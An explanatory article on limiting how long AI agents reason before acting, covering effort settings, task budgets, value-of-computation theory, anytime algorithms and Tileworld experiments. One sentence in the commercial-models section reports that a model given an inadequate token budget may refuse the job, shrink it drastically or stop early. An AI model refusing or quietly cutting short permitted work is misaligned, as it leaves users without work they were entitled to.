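# When AI agents should stop reasoning and act, and why long chains of reasoning are hard to predict

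## What it means to limit an agent's reasoning

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands. Suppose a user tells one to fix the failing tests in a login module. The agent can reason about the bug for another minute, or it can run the tests now and see what fails. The extra minute of reasoning is deliberation, which is computation an agent does to choose its next action. Running the tests is an action, and the resulting list of failures is an observation. Deliberation takes time and money and uses only information the agent already has, whereas an observation adds new information. So the agent, its user or the software it runs in has to determine when the agent has reasoned enough.

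### The agent loop and the chain of thought

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes a session of this kind. The model is prompted to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts, and it first requests a test run. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its actions and enforces its limits. Here it runs the tests and returns three failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file, edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The loop ends when the model sends a message that doesn't request a tool. Reasoning, action and observation alternate throughout the session, and each observation is added to the text the model works from next.

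Deliberation happens inside those steps. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, which is text for its own use, produced by the same procedure. If x is the prompt and z₁ to zₙ are the tokens of the chain, the probability of the whole chain is

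p(z₁, …, zₙ | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

Each token in a chain of reasoning depends on all the tokens before it. The model ends the chain by writing a closing marker, then gives an answer or requests an action. According to OpenAI, the chain runs from several hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the difficulty of the problem, and its models can reason between tool calls as well as at the start.

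Nobody supplies the intermediate questions. Google Cloud's *Thinking* includes a sample chain in which a Gemini model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0. The model tries factoring, reaches x = −2 within a few lines, and then gives itself three more jobs that the prompt never mentioned: the quadratic formula, completing the square, and substituting the answer back into the equation. Reasoning like this is self-directed. The model chooses its own sub-questions, and whatever it concludes about one of them becomes a premise for the next. Here the extra checks changed nothing, since the first answer was right. (In another sample call on the same equation, reasoning took 886 of the 1,525 tokens.)

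A model can reason from a wrong conclusion as easily as from a right one. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a "prefix dominance trap", in which a model commits early to a poor approach and seldom recovers, even when it later checks its own work. The paper is theoretical and takes its figure for the loss, nearly 20% of performance, from experiments by Luo and colleagues. A premise can also persist into later turns of a conversation. Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI made it the default for that family of models to carry available reasoning from earlier turns into later ones.

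### Who sets the limit, and when

A fixed budget is the simplest limit. A person or program sets a number of seconds, tokens, steps or dollars before deliberation starts and doesn't change it during the reasoning. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) gave an early demonstration with reasoning models, using a method called budget forcing. When a chain of thought reached the cap, software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model had to answer from what it had. When the model was about to finish too early, the software suppressed that marker and appended the word "Wait", and the model continued, sometimes catching a mistake. Extending the chains this way raised the model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems, but doing it too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

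With an effort setting, the user picks a level such as "low" or "high" in advance, and the model works out as it goes how much reasoning that level implies for the problem.

A stopping rule operates entirely while deliberation is under way, deciding whether to continue or act. Every reasoning model has one by default, namely its learned tendency to write the closing marker at some point, and developers can train that tendency deliberately. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) that scores a chain of thought z, written for a question x with correct answer y, by the reward

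R = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ · l(z)

The first two terms measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes after the model writes the chain. The last subtracts γ for each of the chain's l(z) tokens. A chain that doesn't make the correct answer more probable therefore gets a negative reward, which becomes more negative as the chain gets longer. Models trained on this reward wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. The reward is based on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus a penalty for the computation used. That idea is much older than language models. A separate program outside the model can also monitor the reasoning and decide when to stop it.

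Interrupts come from outside the agent, often at unplanned times. A user may change the request, a deadline may arrive, or a change in the world may make the current reasoning pointless. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to take in new requirements and change course partway through a task. A chain of thought that is interrupted before it finishes may not contain an answer. Interrupts do the least damage to anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever they are stopped.

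Finally, the harness can enforce a cap on the whole run, which the developer deploying the agent sets beforehand. Anthropic lets developers limit the number of tool-using turns or the dollars spent, but sets neither limit by default. A two-turn limit would have ended the auth.ts session after the agent read the files but before it edited anything. Docker, whose software also runs agents, limits the cost of each session and the time agents spend working in it. Such caps are crude because a count of turns or dollars doesn't measure how close the agent is to finishing, but they work even when the model misjudges when to stop.

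### What the current commercial models offer

As of November 2026, the three largest American developers all combine an effort level, which the model interprets, with an output cap, which their servers enforce. The settings below come from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Effort* and *Task budgets*, and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the models just before Gemini 4.

| Developer | Setting | What it covers | Status |
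|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning effort | Reasoning within a response | Advisory |
| OpenAI | Maximum output tokens | One response, reasoning included | Enforced |
| Anthropic | Effort | All output in a response, tool calls included | Advisory |
| Anthropic | Task budget (in beta) | A whole agent loop, tool results included | Advisory |
| Anthropic | Maximum tokens | One request, reasoning included | Enforced |
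| Google | Thinking level | Reasoning within a response | Advisory |
| Google | Maximum output tokens | One response, reasoning included | Enforced |

The effort levels look similar across companies. Claude Fable 5.2 has five, from "low" to "max", and defaults to "high". Anthropic advises users that "high" already provides most of the gain in capability, and that "max" costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain. OpenAI's levels vary by model, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn reasoning off. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its reasoning guide, lists four levels for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which defaults to "high", and three for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, which default to "medium". Google Cloud also warns that a model may answer some requests without reasoning, whatever the setting.

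An advisory setting may limit reasoning only loosely, and a lower setting need not produce less reasoning on any particular call. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* described thinking levels as relative allowances, not strict guarantees about tokens. In *thinkingLevel*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user listed nine calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the "low" level, on tasks the user considered equally complex. Seven of the calls used between 100 and about 3,200 reasoning tokens, while the other two used almost 63,000 each. One of those two prompts used 1,203 when sent again at "medium". These logs come from a few users of an older and smaller model, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

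An agent's effort level affects its actions as well as the length of its reasoning. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls and goes straight to action. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at high effort the company's coding agent reads more files, verifies more and goes further before checking in with the user, while at low effort it asks for context rather than spending tokens working something out. A user who lowers effort to get less reasoning and more testing may well get less of both. Anthropic notes that Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for fast, high-volume work, is more likely to skip a search or a check at "low" in long agent prompts.

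AI companies are phasing out numerical budgets that apply only to reasoning. Users of Gemini 2.5 could set one in tokens, which Google Cloud called a soft limit, but Google replaced it with levels in Gemini 3. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 among the models that return an error if a user sets a reasoning budget by hand. Fable 5.2 also determines when and how much to think, as Anthropic puts it, and the user controls only how deeply it thinks.

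Numeric limits have returned in the form of task budgets, which cover the whole task. The model receives a running countdown of the tokens left for its entire loop and can pace itself. In Anthropic's example, a user gives Claude 100,000 tokens to audit some code for security problems. Claude uses 5,000 on reasoning and a first command, leaving 95,000. The command's output takes 2,800, and further reasoning with a second command takes 4,000, leaving 88,200. A second result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000 bring the countdown to 81,000. The model may exceed its budget to finish an action if stopping halfway would do more harm. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that a model given an obviously inadequate budget, such as 20,000 tokens for a multi-hour coding job, might refuse the job, shrink it drastically or stop early.

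Enforced caps can instead leave the user without an answer. Google's cap cuts the model off without otherwise changing how much it reasons, so the model can be stopped partway through its reasoning, which the user still pays for. OpenAI describes the same outcome and recommends that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. Google suggests lowering the thinking level instead of setting a small cap. Anyone who needs both a firm spending limit and a usable answer has to combine the two kinds of setting, as Anthropic also recommends for task budgets.

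### What delay costs

Suppose the login bug is live, so customers cannot get into their accounts while the agent reasons. Delay then has three drawbacks. The most obvious is the cost of computation. Every token takes machine time, and OpenAI and Google both charge for reasoning tokens even though users see at most a summary of them. This cost grows with the length of the chain, even if nothing else changes while the agent reasons.

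Reasoning also delays useful action. While an agent thinks about a bug that has locked customers out, they stay locked out, and a quick test run might have shown the agent where the bug was. Developers and researchers call reasoning "overthinking" when it continues past the point where it improves the result. The word also fits reasoning done in place of an action that would have supplied the missing information.

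The remaining problem is that the world can change while an agent reasons, leaving its plan out of date. If a colleague edits auth.ts while the agent is working from the version it read ten minutes ago, the agent can reason flawlessly to a fix for a version that no longer exists. Longer deliberation increases this risk, even if it costs nothing to run.

The amount of computation an agent uses and the time it takes can vary separately. For example, OpenAI offers faster serving modes for GPT-6 Astra, which reduce missed opportunities and the risk of an outdated plan by shortening the wait, but the model still generates just as many tokens. A mathematics problem doesn't change while the model works, so only computation matters unless someone is waiting for the answer. In a real-time environment, which keeps changing while the agent deliberates, the price of the tokens may matter less than the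 delay.

Since around 1990, researchers have studied these trade-offs in game programs, simulated robots and, more recently, language model agents. They have asked when an agent should stop reasoning and act, and how far anyone, including the agent, can foresee what further reasoning would produce. The first question depends on the second, because a rule that stops once further reasoning is no longer worthwhile needs some estimate of what that reasoning would bring. Such an estimate is hard to get for a chain of thought in which every step depends on the steps before it.

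## Game programs that price each step of thought

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built game-playing programs that estimated whether each step of their own search was worth the time. Before examining a position, a program calculated how much examining it was likely to improve the next move, and compared that with the value of the time it would take. When no remaining position was worth the time, the program moved. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop. Board games were convenient for trying it because the search breaks into thousands of small, similar steps, and the board stays the same while the program searches, so delay uses up only time on the clock.

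### How the Othello programs searched

A conventional program for a game such as Othello looks ahead through a tree. The root is the current position, and each branch is a legal move leading to a new position, or node. The program usually can't follow the tree to the end of the game, so at some depth it applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position. It passes these scores back up the tree, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and its opponent will choose the lowest. The standard method, alpha-beta search, does this to a fixed depth and skips branches that provably cannot affect the result. It searches all other branches to full depth, even when one move is already far ahead of the others.

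*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treated each step of the search as a decision whose utility its program, MGSS*, could estimate. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a 1990 paper that went online much later, describes an improved version called MGSS2. The older program expanded a node by generating every position one move beyond it, while MGSS2 generated those positions one at a time and could abandon a node as soon as the rest no longer looked worth the effort.

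Suppose the best move found so far has an estimated value of α, and the program is considering whether to examine a position j that lies somewhere beyond a different move, i. The examination will change the estimate for move i to some new value x. The program doesn't know x in advance, but it has a probability density p(x) for it. The expected benefit of the step is

benefit = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x greater than α

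If x is below α, the program still plays its current best move and gains nothing. If x is higher, the program switches to move i and gains x − α. For positions that follow the current best move, the calculation is reversed, and the program gains if it finds that this move is worse than the runner-up.

The density came from statistics on how widely the scores of successor positions tend to spread in Othello. MGSS2 also had to calculate how much a change at j would affect the value at the top of the tree. Often it has no effect, for instance when the opponent has a strong reply elsewhere and will never allow position j. Russell derived quick tests for such irrelevant nodes, and the program skipped them without calculating the integral.

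MGSS2 repeatedly performed the step with the highest net value, defined as benefit minus cost, until no step had a positive net value. Then it played the move with the highest expected value. The net value calculation therefore determined both which position to examine next and when to stop.

Russell tested MGSS2 against alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function, starting from randomly generated positions. For each search depth, he adjusted how heavily MGSS2 penalized time until it played at least as well as alpha-beta, so the number of nodes searched is more informative than the number of wins.

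| Alpha-beta depth | Wins, MGSS2 to alpha-beta | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8–8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6–2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, MGSS2 examined about one sixtieth as many nodes as alpha-beta. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, and Russell called the results preliminary. The difference in nodes is too large to put down to luck, but MGSS2 did more work on each node. At depth 6, it would still have saved time if it took 50 times as long per node as alpha-beta. At depth 2, where alpha-beta examined just under five times as many nodes, MGSS2 would have saved time only if it took less than about five times as long per node.

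The earlier MGSS* also beat alpha-beta soundly while expanding significantly fewer nodes. Russell and Wefald collected this work in their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*. Parsons, in *Book reviews*, noted similarly encouraging results on the sliding-tile 15-puzzle and a computer vision problem.

### The value of a computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea behind these programs to information value theory, which Ronald Howard developed in 1966 to work out what a decision-maker should pay to learn a fact. In 1968 James Matheson applied the theory to computations, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea for controlling search in chess. Good later used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. From 1987 Eric Horvitz developed the approach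 for programs that reason from uncertain evidence and must choose when to halt and act. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy worked on procedures that can stop at any time. Russell and Wefald added an explicit model of what each computational step might reveal, and built a working game player that used it.

The definition needs only a little notation. Let m(a) be the agent's current estimate of the value of action a. If the agent acts now, it picks the action with the highest estimate and expects to get max m(a). Alternatively, it can first do a computation S, at a cost of c. The computation produces some result e, and the agent's estimates become m(a | e). It then picks the best action under the new estimates. Averaging over the possible results, the agent expects E[max m(a | e)] − c. The value of computation is the difference between the two options:

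VOC(S) = E[max m(a | e)] − max m(a) − c

The MGSS programs run the computation with the highest value as long as that value is positive, and otherwise make a move. The Othello integral gives this value for a computation that affects a single move, before subtracting a penalty for the time it takes.

For example, suppose action A is worth 10. The agent believes action B is worth 8, and one computation will reveal it to be 4 or 12 with equal chance. Without computing, the agent chooses A and gets 10. If it computes, it still chooses A and gets 10 when B is worth 4, but it chooses B and gets 12 when B is worth 12. The average is ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 = 11, so the gain is 1, and the agent should compute only if the resources this uses are worth less than 1. If the two possible values were 7 and 9, the computation would gain nothing, because the agent would choose A either way.

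Subtracting a single cost c assumes that a delay lowers the value of every action equally, by an amount that depends only on the length of the delay. The survey *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) starts from a more general model, in which the utility of each action can change over time and benefit can be separated from cost only under this assumption. The assumption fits a game clock well, but it doesn't fit a choice between going to a shop that is about to close and ordering online, because waiting removes the first option without affecting the second.

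The value of a computation is never negative if we leave aside the time and other resources it uses. Tuisov (2026) proves this in *Search as Computation Allocation*. The agent can always ignore the result and take the action it had already chosen, so choosing again cannot lower its expected value. The proof assumes that the agent draws correct conclusions from the result. An agent that misreads its own computations can end up with a worse action than the one it started with, even if the computing used no resources.

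Tuisov also shows that information is a poor substitute for decision value. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth either 9.99 or 10.01, with equal chance. A computation that reveals B's value settles which action is better, but gains only 0.005 on average. A program that chose computations by how much uncertainty they removed would rate this one as highly as the computation that revealed 4 or 12. Choosing by information gain can lead a program to a computation with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value. The two measures coincide when the final task is to state probabilities, rather than to choose a move, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth.

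The value of examining one option also depends on the alternatives. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third option has a known value. If the known value is 0, checking option 2 gains nothing, because the agent will choose that option whatever it finds, while checking option 1 gains 0.25. If the known value is 1, checking option 2 gains 0.375 and becomes the better check. A program therefore has to compare lines of thought again whenever its other estimates change, rather than give each one a fixed priority.

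### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

The formula above treats the next computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption, and used it because it made their programs fast enough to run. They also showed that it was "untenable in general", since a computation is sometimes useful only because it makes another one worth doing.

Let A be worth 10 again, and let B be worth 8 plus two unknown amounts, each of which is +1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance. Each reading reveals one of the amounts, so after one reading the agent estimates B at either 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so one reading cannot change the choice, and its one-step value is zero minus the penalty for taking it. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore acts immediately, however small the penalty is.

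Now consider an agent that takes the first reading and continues only if it is positive. If the first amount is negative, B can't be worth more than 8, and the agent chooses A. If it is positive, the agent takes the second reading, which shows that B is worth either 11 or 8. B is worth 11 one time in four, and on those occasions the agent gains 1 by switching, which comes to 0.25 on average. It always takes the first reading and takes the second half the time, so it uses 1.5 readings on average. With a cost of c per reading, the plan pays if 0.25 is more than 1.5c, that is, if a reading costs less than 1/6. (Always taking both readings would pay only below 1/8, so part of the value comes from being able to stop halfway.)

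The full definition of the value of computation allows for this. If V(s) is the best expected outcome from the agent's present state of knowledge s, then

V(s) = max { max m(a), max over S of ( E[V(s′)] − c ) }

where s′ is the state of knowledge after computation S. The agent either acts on its current estimates or pays for a computation and then continues as well as possible. It should stop when no computation is worth its cost by this standard.

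A one-step rule can stop too early but never continues too long, at least if the agent's probabilities are right. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy also computes. They also proved that the optimal policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the example, perfect information about B is worth 0.25 and each reading carries a penalty of 0.1, so the optimal policy can average at most 2.5 readings, and it actually averages 1.5.

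That limit applies to the average, and a single case can run much longer. In another of their examples, one option is worth ½ and the other succeeds with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure leaves it exactly as undecided as before. If the first simulation is worth running, so is another whenever successes and failures are tied, because past simulations don't affect the value of the next one. If ties keep recurring, even an agent following the best possible policy will use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth.

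Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy is a compromise between looking one step ahead and full lookahead. It considers longer sequences of computations, but only those that concern a single action, which would be enough to find the two-reading plan for B. They developed such rules partly for Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program evaluates a move by simulating many partly random continuations of the game. The usual rule for choosing the next simulation, UCT, comes from the theory of slot machines, where every trial wins or loses real money. A simulated loss uses only computing time, so slot-machine rules avoid poor-looking moves more than they should. They also don't determine when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues' rules, based on the value of information, did better in Go. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) likewise reports that earlier researchers achieved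 significant improvements by changing the selection rule only at the root of the tree.

### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Judging whether each step is worth its time requires access to the inside of the search. An alternative is to measure how good the whole procedure's answers are after one second, two seconds and so on. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) illustrates this with a robot that has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, so it may have several seconds for one and very little time for the next. A classifier that always needs the same number of seconds will be too slow for some objects and will waste time on others.

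Dean and Boddy used the term "anytime algorithms" for procedures that a program can suspend and resume with almost no overhead, that return some answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Many familiar methods qualify, such as a route planner that starts with any tour of the delivery addresses and keeps shortening it.

The performance profile of an anytime algorithm gives its expected quality as a function of running time, usually from statistics on past runs. Together with a cost of time, it determines when to stop. Suppose the expected quality after t seconds is 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) and each second costs 2. The net value is

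N(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) − 2t

The net value changes at a rate of 10e^(−t/10) − 2. At the start, each second adds about 10 in quality and subtracts 2 for time, so continuing raises the net value. The rate reaches zero when e^(−t/10) = 1/5, at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 seconds. By then the quality is 80 and the total deduction for time is about 32, leaving a net value of about 48. At 30 seconds the quality is 95, but the net value has dropped to 35. If each second subtracted more than 10, the best choice would be not to start.

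In this example, looking one step ahead gives the right answer because each second adds less than the one before. Once another second isn't worth the time, no later second can be. Real algorithms often improve less regularly. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that many have a setup phase with no improvement at all. Others get stuck, then improve again after switching to a different kind of change. A robot's path planner may make small refinements to a route on one side of an obstacle, then discover a much shorter route on the other side. A one-step rule would stop any of these algorithms during the flat stretch.

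Some algorithms trade time for quality but can't stop at an arbitrary moment. Shlomo Zilberstein and his collaborators distinguish interruptible algorithms, which have an answer ready at any time, from contract algorithms, which need to know their total running time at the start. A contract algorithm may use that time limit to choose how deeply or widely to search, and it may have no answer if it stops early. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) explain in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that the standard way to make a contract algorithm interruptible is to run it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits and keep the last finished answer.

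If each contract is twice as long as the one before, the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and they finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. Suppose the interruption comes after 30 seconds. The 16-second run hasn't finished, so the answer comes from the 8-second run. An agent that knew the deadline could have run a single 30-second contract, which is 3.75 times as long. In general, if the last finished run took L seconds, the finished runs took less than 2L in total and the unfinished one has used less than another 2L, so the interruption comes before 4L. Once the first run has finished, the answer therefore always comes from a run more than a quarter as long as the one the agent could have made if it had known the deadline.

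The loss in quality depends on the performance profile. With the profile above, an 8-second run has an expected quality of 55 and a 30-second run has 95, so the factor of four can matter a lot. Zilberstein et al. show in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* how to choose the best sequence of contracts, including when the agent has statistical information about the deadline.

### Deciding how long to think also takes time

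Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If an agent should think only when thinking is worth the time, then it seems it should also work out whether that calculation is worth the time, and so on without end. This is the regress objection to metareasoning. Parsons raised a practical form of it in his review of Russell and Wefald's book. Their method needs probabilities and utilities, and he thought finding these under time pressure was much like the original problem of finding the best node to examine. Russell conceded that the formula in MGSS2 was "not that easy to evaluate on the fly".

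Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the exact calculation is very hard for several basic forms of the problem, including one in which the agent knows every performance profile perfectly. They imagine a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must have delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. An anytime algorithm can improve the routes for each city, and the company has to divide the five hours among them. The best division gives three hours to the first city and two to the second, for a saving of 2.5. With a sixth hour, the company should spend all six on the third city, for a saving of 4. An hour-by-hour comparison would never select the third city, because its routes take a long time to show any benefit.

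Dividing time in this way is NP-complete, even when every profile consists of a few straight lines. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe none can. The proof translates the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, into a problem about profiles. An item's weight becomes a setup time with no improvement, and its value becomes the improvement that follows. If every profile has diminishing returns from the start, the agent can use an efficient method that Dean and Boddy had already given. It works backwards from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to whichever procedure is improving fastest.

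Uncertainty about test results makes the problem hard in a different way. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites, which may contain gold, silver or copper, and has five units of time for tests. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then use the remaining time to test for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. Because the best second test depends on the result of the first, the robot has to compare branching plans, and their number grows very quickly. Just finding the best first test is NP-hard, even if the agent can test each action only once and every action turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. When the agent must choose tests to work out which state the world is in, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is generally thought to be harder still.

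These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, so they rule out a fast method that always allocates thinking time perfectly, but not one that usually allocates it better than a fixed-depth search. MGSS2 was one such method. Its programmer avoided the regress by giving it a fixed, fast rule for valuing computations, and the program never deliberated about the rule. Tables prepared in advance supplied most of the numbers, and the relevance tests removed many nodes before any calculation. Such a rule is worthwhile if it saves more computation than it uses, which has to be tested empirically. The node counts above measure the reduction in search but not the computation the rule uses.

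Russell later proposed a different standard of success, called bounded optimality. Schut and Wooldridge contrast it with perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every moment, and with metalevel rationality, which requires the best choice of computations. Bounded optimality applies to the program as a whole. For a machine M and an environment E, the bounded optimal program is

l* = argmax over programs l that run on M of V(l, M, E)

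where V is the expected utility of what the machine actually does when it runs l. All the time that l spends thinking, or thinking about thinking, is already included in V. If a chess program devotes two seconds a move to metareasoning and would have played better by searching for those two seconds, it's simply a worse program. There's no regress, because the agent no longer has to justify its own deliberation. The designer now has the difficult job of finding a good program, but can do it before the clock starts.

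Machine learning can take over part of that search. A designer trains a policy on many example problems, and the policy then decides very quickly whether to continue. *Learning to select computations* (2017), by Callaway and colleagues, estimates the full value of a computation as a weighted mixture of quantities that are easier to calculate, including the one-step value and the value of perfect information. The weights come from training. The mixture outperformed methods that used only the one-step value, but Budd, Lacerda and Hawes object in *Stop! Planner Time* (2024) that calculating those quantities becomes too slow on larger problems. Other researchers have since trained language models to decide when to plan in a game and when to stop reasoning.

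Most work on stopping has also assumed that the agent knows how good its current answer is. That is reasonable for a route planner, which can measure the length of its best route, but not when actions have uncertain outcomes. In that case the planner produces a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation that might arise, and it usually has only a rough estimate of how well the policy will work. Evaluating the policy properly would take time that the planner needs for improving it.

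Budd and colleagues dropped the assumption. Their controller tracks signs of progress inside the planner, such as the number of simulated trials and the depth of the search tree, along with a short description of the problem. In a car-racing task, the description includes the car's top speed and the chance that it fails to accelerate. At each step the controller either lets the planner continue, possibly with different settings, or ends planning and starts executing the current plan. During training, simulations measure how well the finished plan performs, and the controller learns to predict this from the signs and the description. In effect, it learns a performance profile that varies with the problem. The method worked in two test domains, but the designers still had to choose the signs by hand, and nothing guarantees that the controller will stop at a good time on problems unlike those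 in training.

That controller decides once when to stop planning, and the agent then carries out the whole plan. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) extends it to agents that alternate between planning and acting. In one example, a robot crosses a radioactive area, where every second of thought adds to its exposure. The robot should stop to plan where radiation is low, then drive through the dangerous parts without pausing. A one-step rule can't find this strategy because it only compares planning now with acting now, without accounting for the fact that planning a few metres further on will add less exposure. The learned controller outperformed existing fixed and adaptive controllers on two families of problems.

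## Simulated robots that must decide when to reconsider a plan

Unlike an Othello board, a robot's surroundings can change while the robot plans, and again after it has set off. Checking whether its plan is still the best one takes time it could spend moving, so the robot must decide how often to check. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this problem with a simulated robot, varying how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how readily the robot reconsidered its plan.

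### Plans as commitments

The experiments tested a theory that came partly from philosophy. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argued that an agent with limited time should treat its plans as commitments. For example, someone who has decided to attend a meeting doesn't keep weighing everything else she could do that day. She works out how to get there on time and ignores options that would make her miss it. The plan saves reasoning by giving her a definite problem to solve and by ruling out most alternatives before she spends time on them.

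Plans save reasoning only if they are fairly stable, since an agent that constantly reopens its decisions has to reason through them again. Plans can still be partial. An agent can commit to buying a book and leave the route to the shop and the choice of credit card for later, because details settled far in advance often turn out to be useless.

In the design that Bratman and colleagues proposed, a compatibility filter quickly checks every new option for conflicts with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about compatible options and normally drops incompatible ones without further thought, but a filter override lists conditions under which it should consider an incompatible option anyway. When one of these conditions is met, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and deliberates about whether to keep that part or adopt the new option. The override is therefore an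 interrupt condition that only reopens the decision, and the agent may well go back to what it was doing.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty display and brings a new picture tube because it assumes the old one has burnt out. When it arrives, it finds something that conflicts with that plan in some way.

| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Result | Did the choice pay? |
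|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turns it up, which is much cheaper than a new tube | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but the deliberation costs more than it gains | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Loses nothing | Yes |
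| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Misses a worthwhile improvement | No |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | No | Saves time worth more than the improvement | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in such a case and bold when it keeps to its plan. No setting of the override avoids every bad outcome. If tubes are expensive, a sensitive override will often save the price of one, but it will also trigger some pointless deliberation about old tubes. A less sensitive override reduces this deliberation but misses more savings. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

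### Bold and cautious robots in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing such strategies. A robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes to earn points, while holes appear and vanish. The experimenter controls how the world behaves and how the robot manages its reasoning. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the world the robot was in.

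Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version without tiles, in which the robot scored by reaching a hole. They built the robot on the Procedural Reasoning System, a program for agents that must act while their surroundings change. Making each plan took a set amount of time, and the world kept changing meanwhile. They measured effectiveness by the robot's score as a share of the score it could have achieved. The bold robot reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, the cautious robot reconsidered at every step, and intermediate robots reconsidered after a fixed number of steps.

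Bold robots did better in slowly changing worlds, where they wasted no time on reopening decisions, while cautious robots did best in worlds that changed very fast. That is how Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, summarises the results. (Cariani would prefer to call the bold robots "stubborn", since never changing one's plans isn't especially bold.)

Planning time also matters. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge plotted the effectiveness of bold and cautious robots in a similar world, a 20-by-20 grid where each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock. They varied the rate of change, measured in ticks per robot step, from 1 to 80. Forming a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They ran each simulation for 15,000 steps and repeated it 25 times.

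When planning took no time, the bold robot won at low rates of change and the cautious robot won above a rate of about 28. At that rate a hole lasts for only about 9 to 34 of the robot's steps, so a bold robot will often be walking towards a hole that has already gone. The bold robot's win in slowly changing worlds is harder to explain. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it's better to stick with a plan when little is likely to change, but that doesn't explain why replanning should lower the score when it takes no time. When planning took four steps, the cautious robot suffered most, because it made a new plan before every move and so spent four fifths of its time planning.

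In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The robot now had more to deliberate about, because it had to keep itself fueled, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed robot seldom reconsidered a plan before finishing it, while the least committed always stopped to consider any change it perceived.

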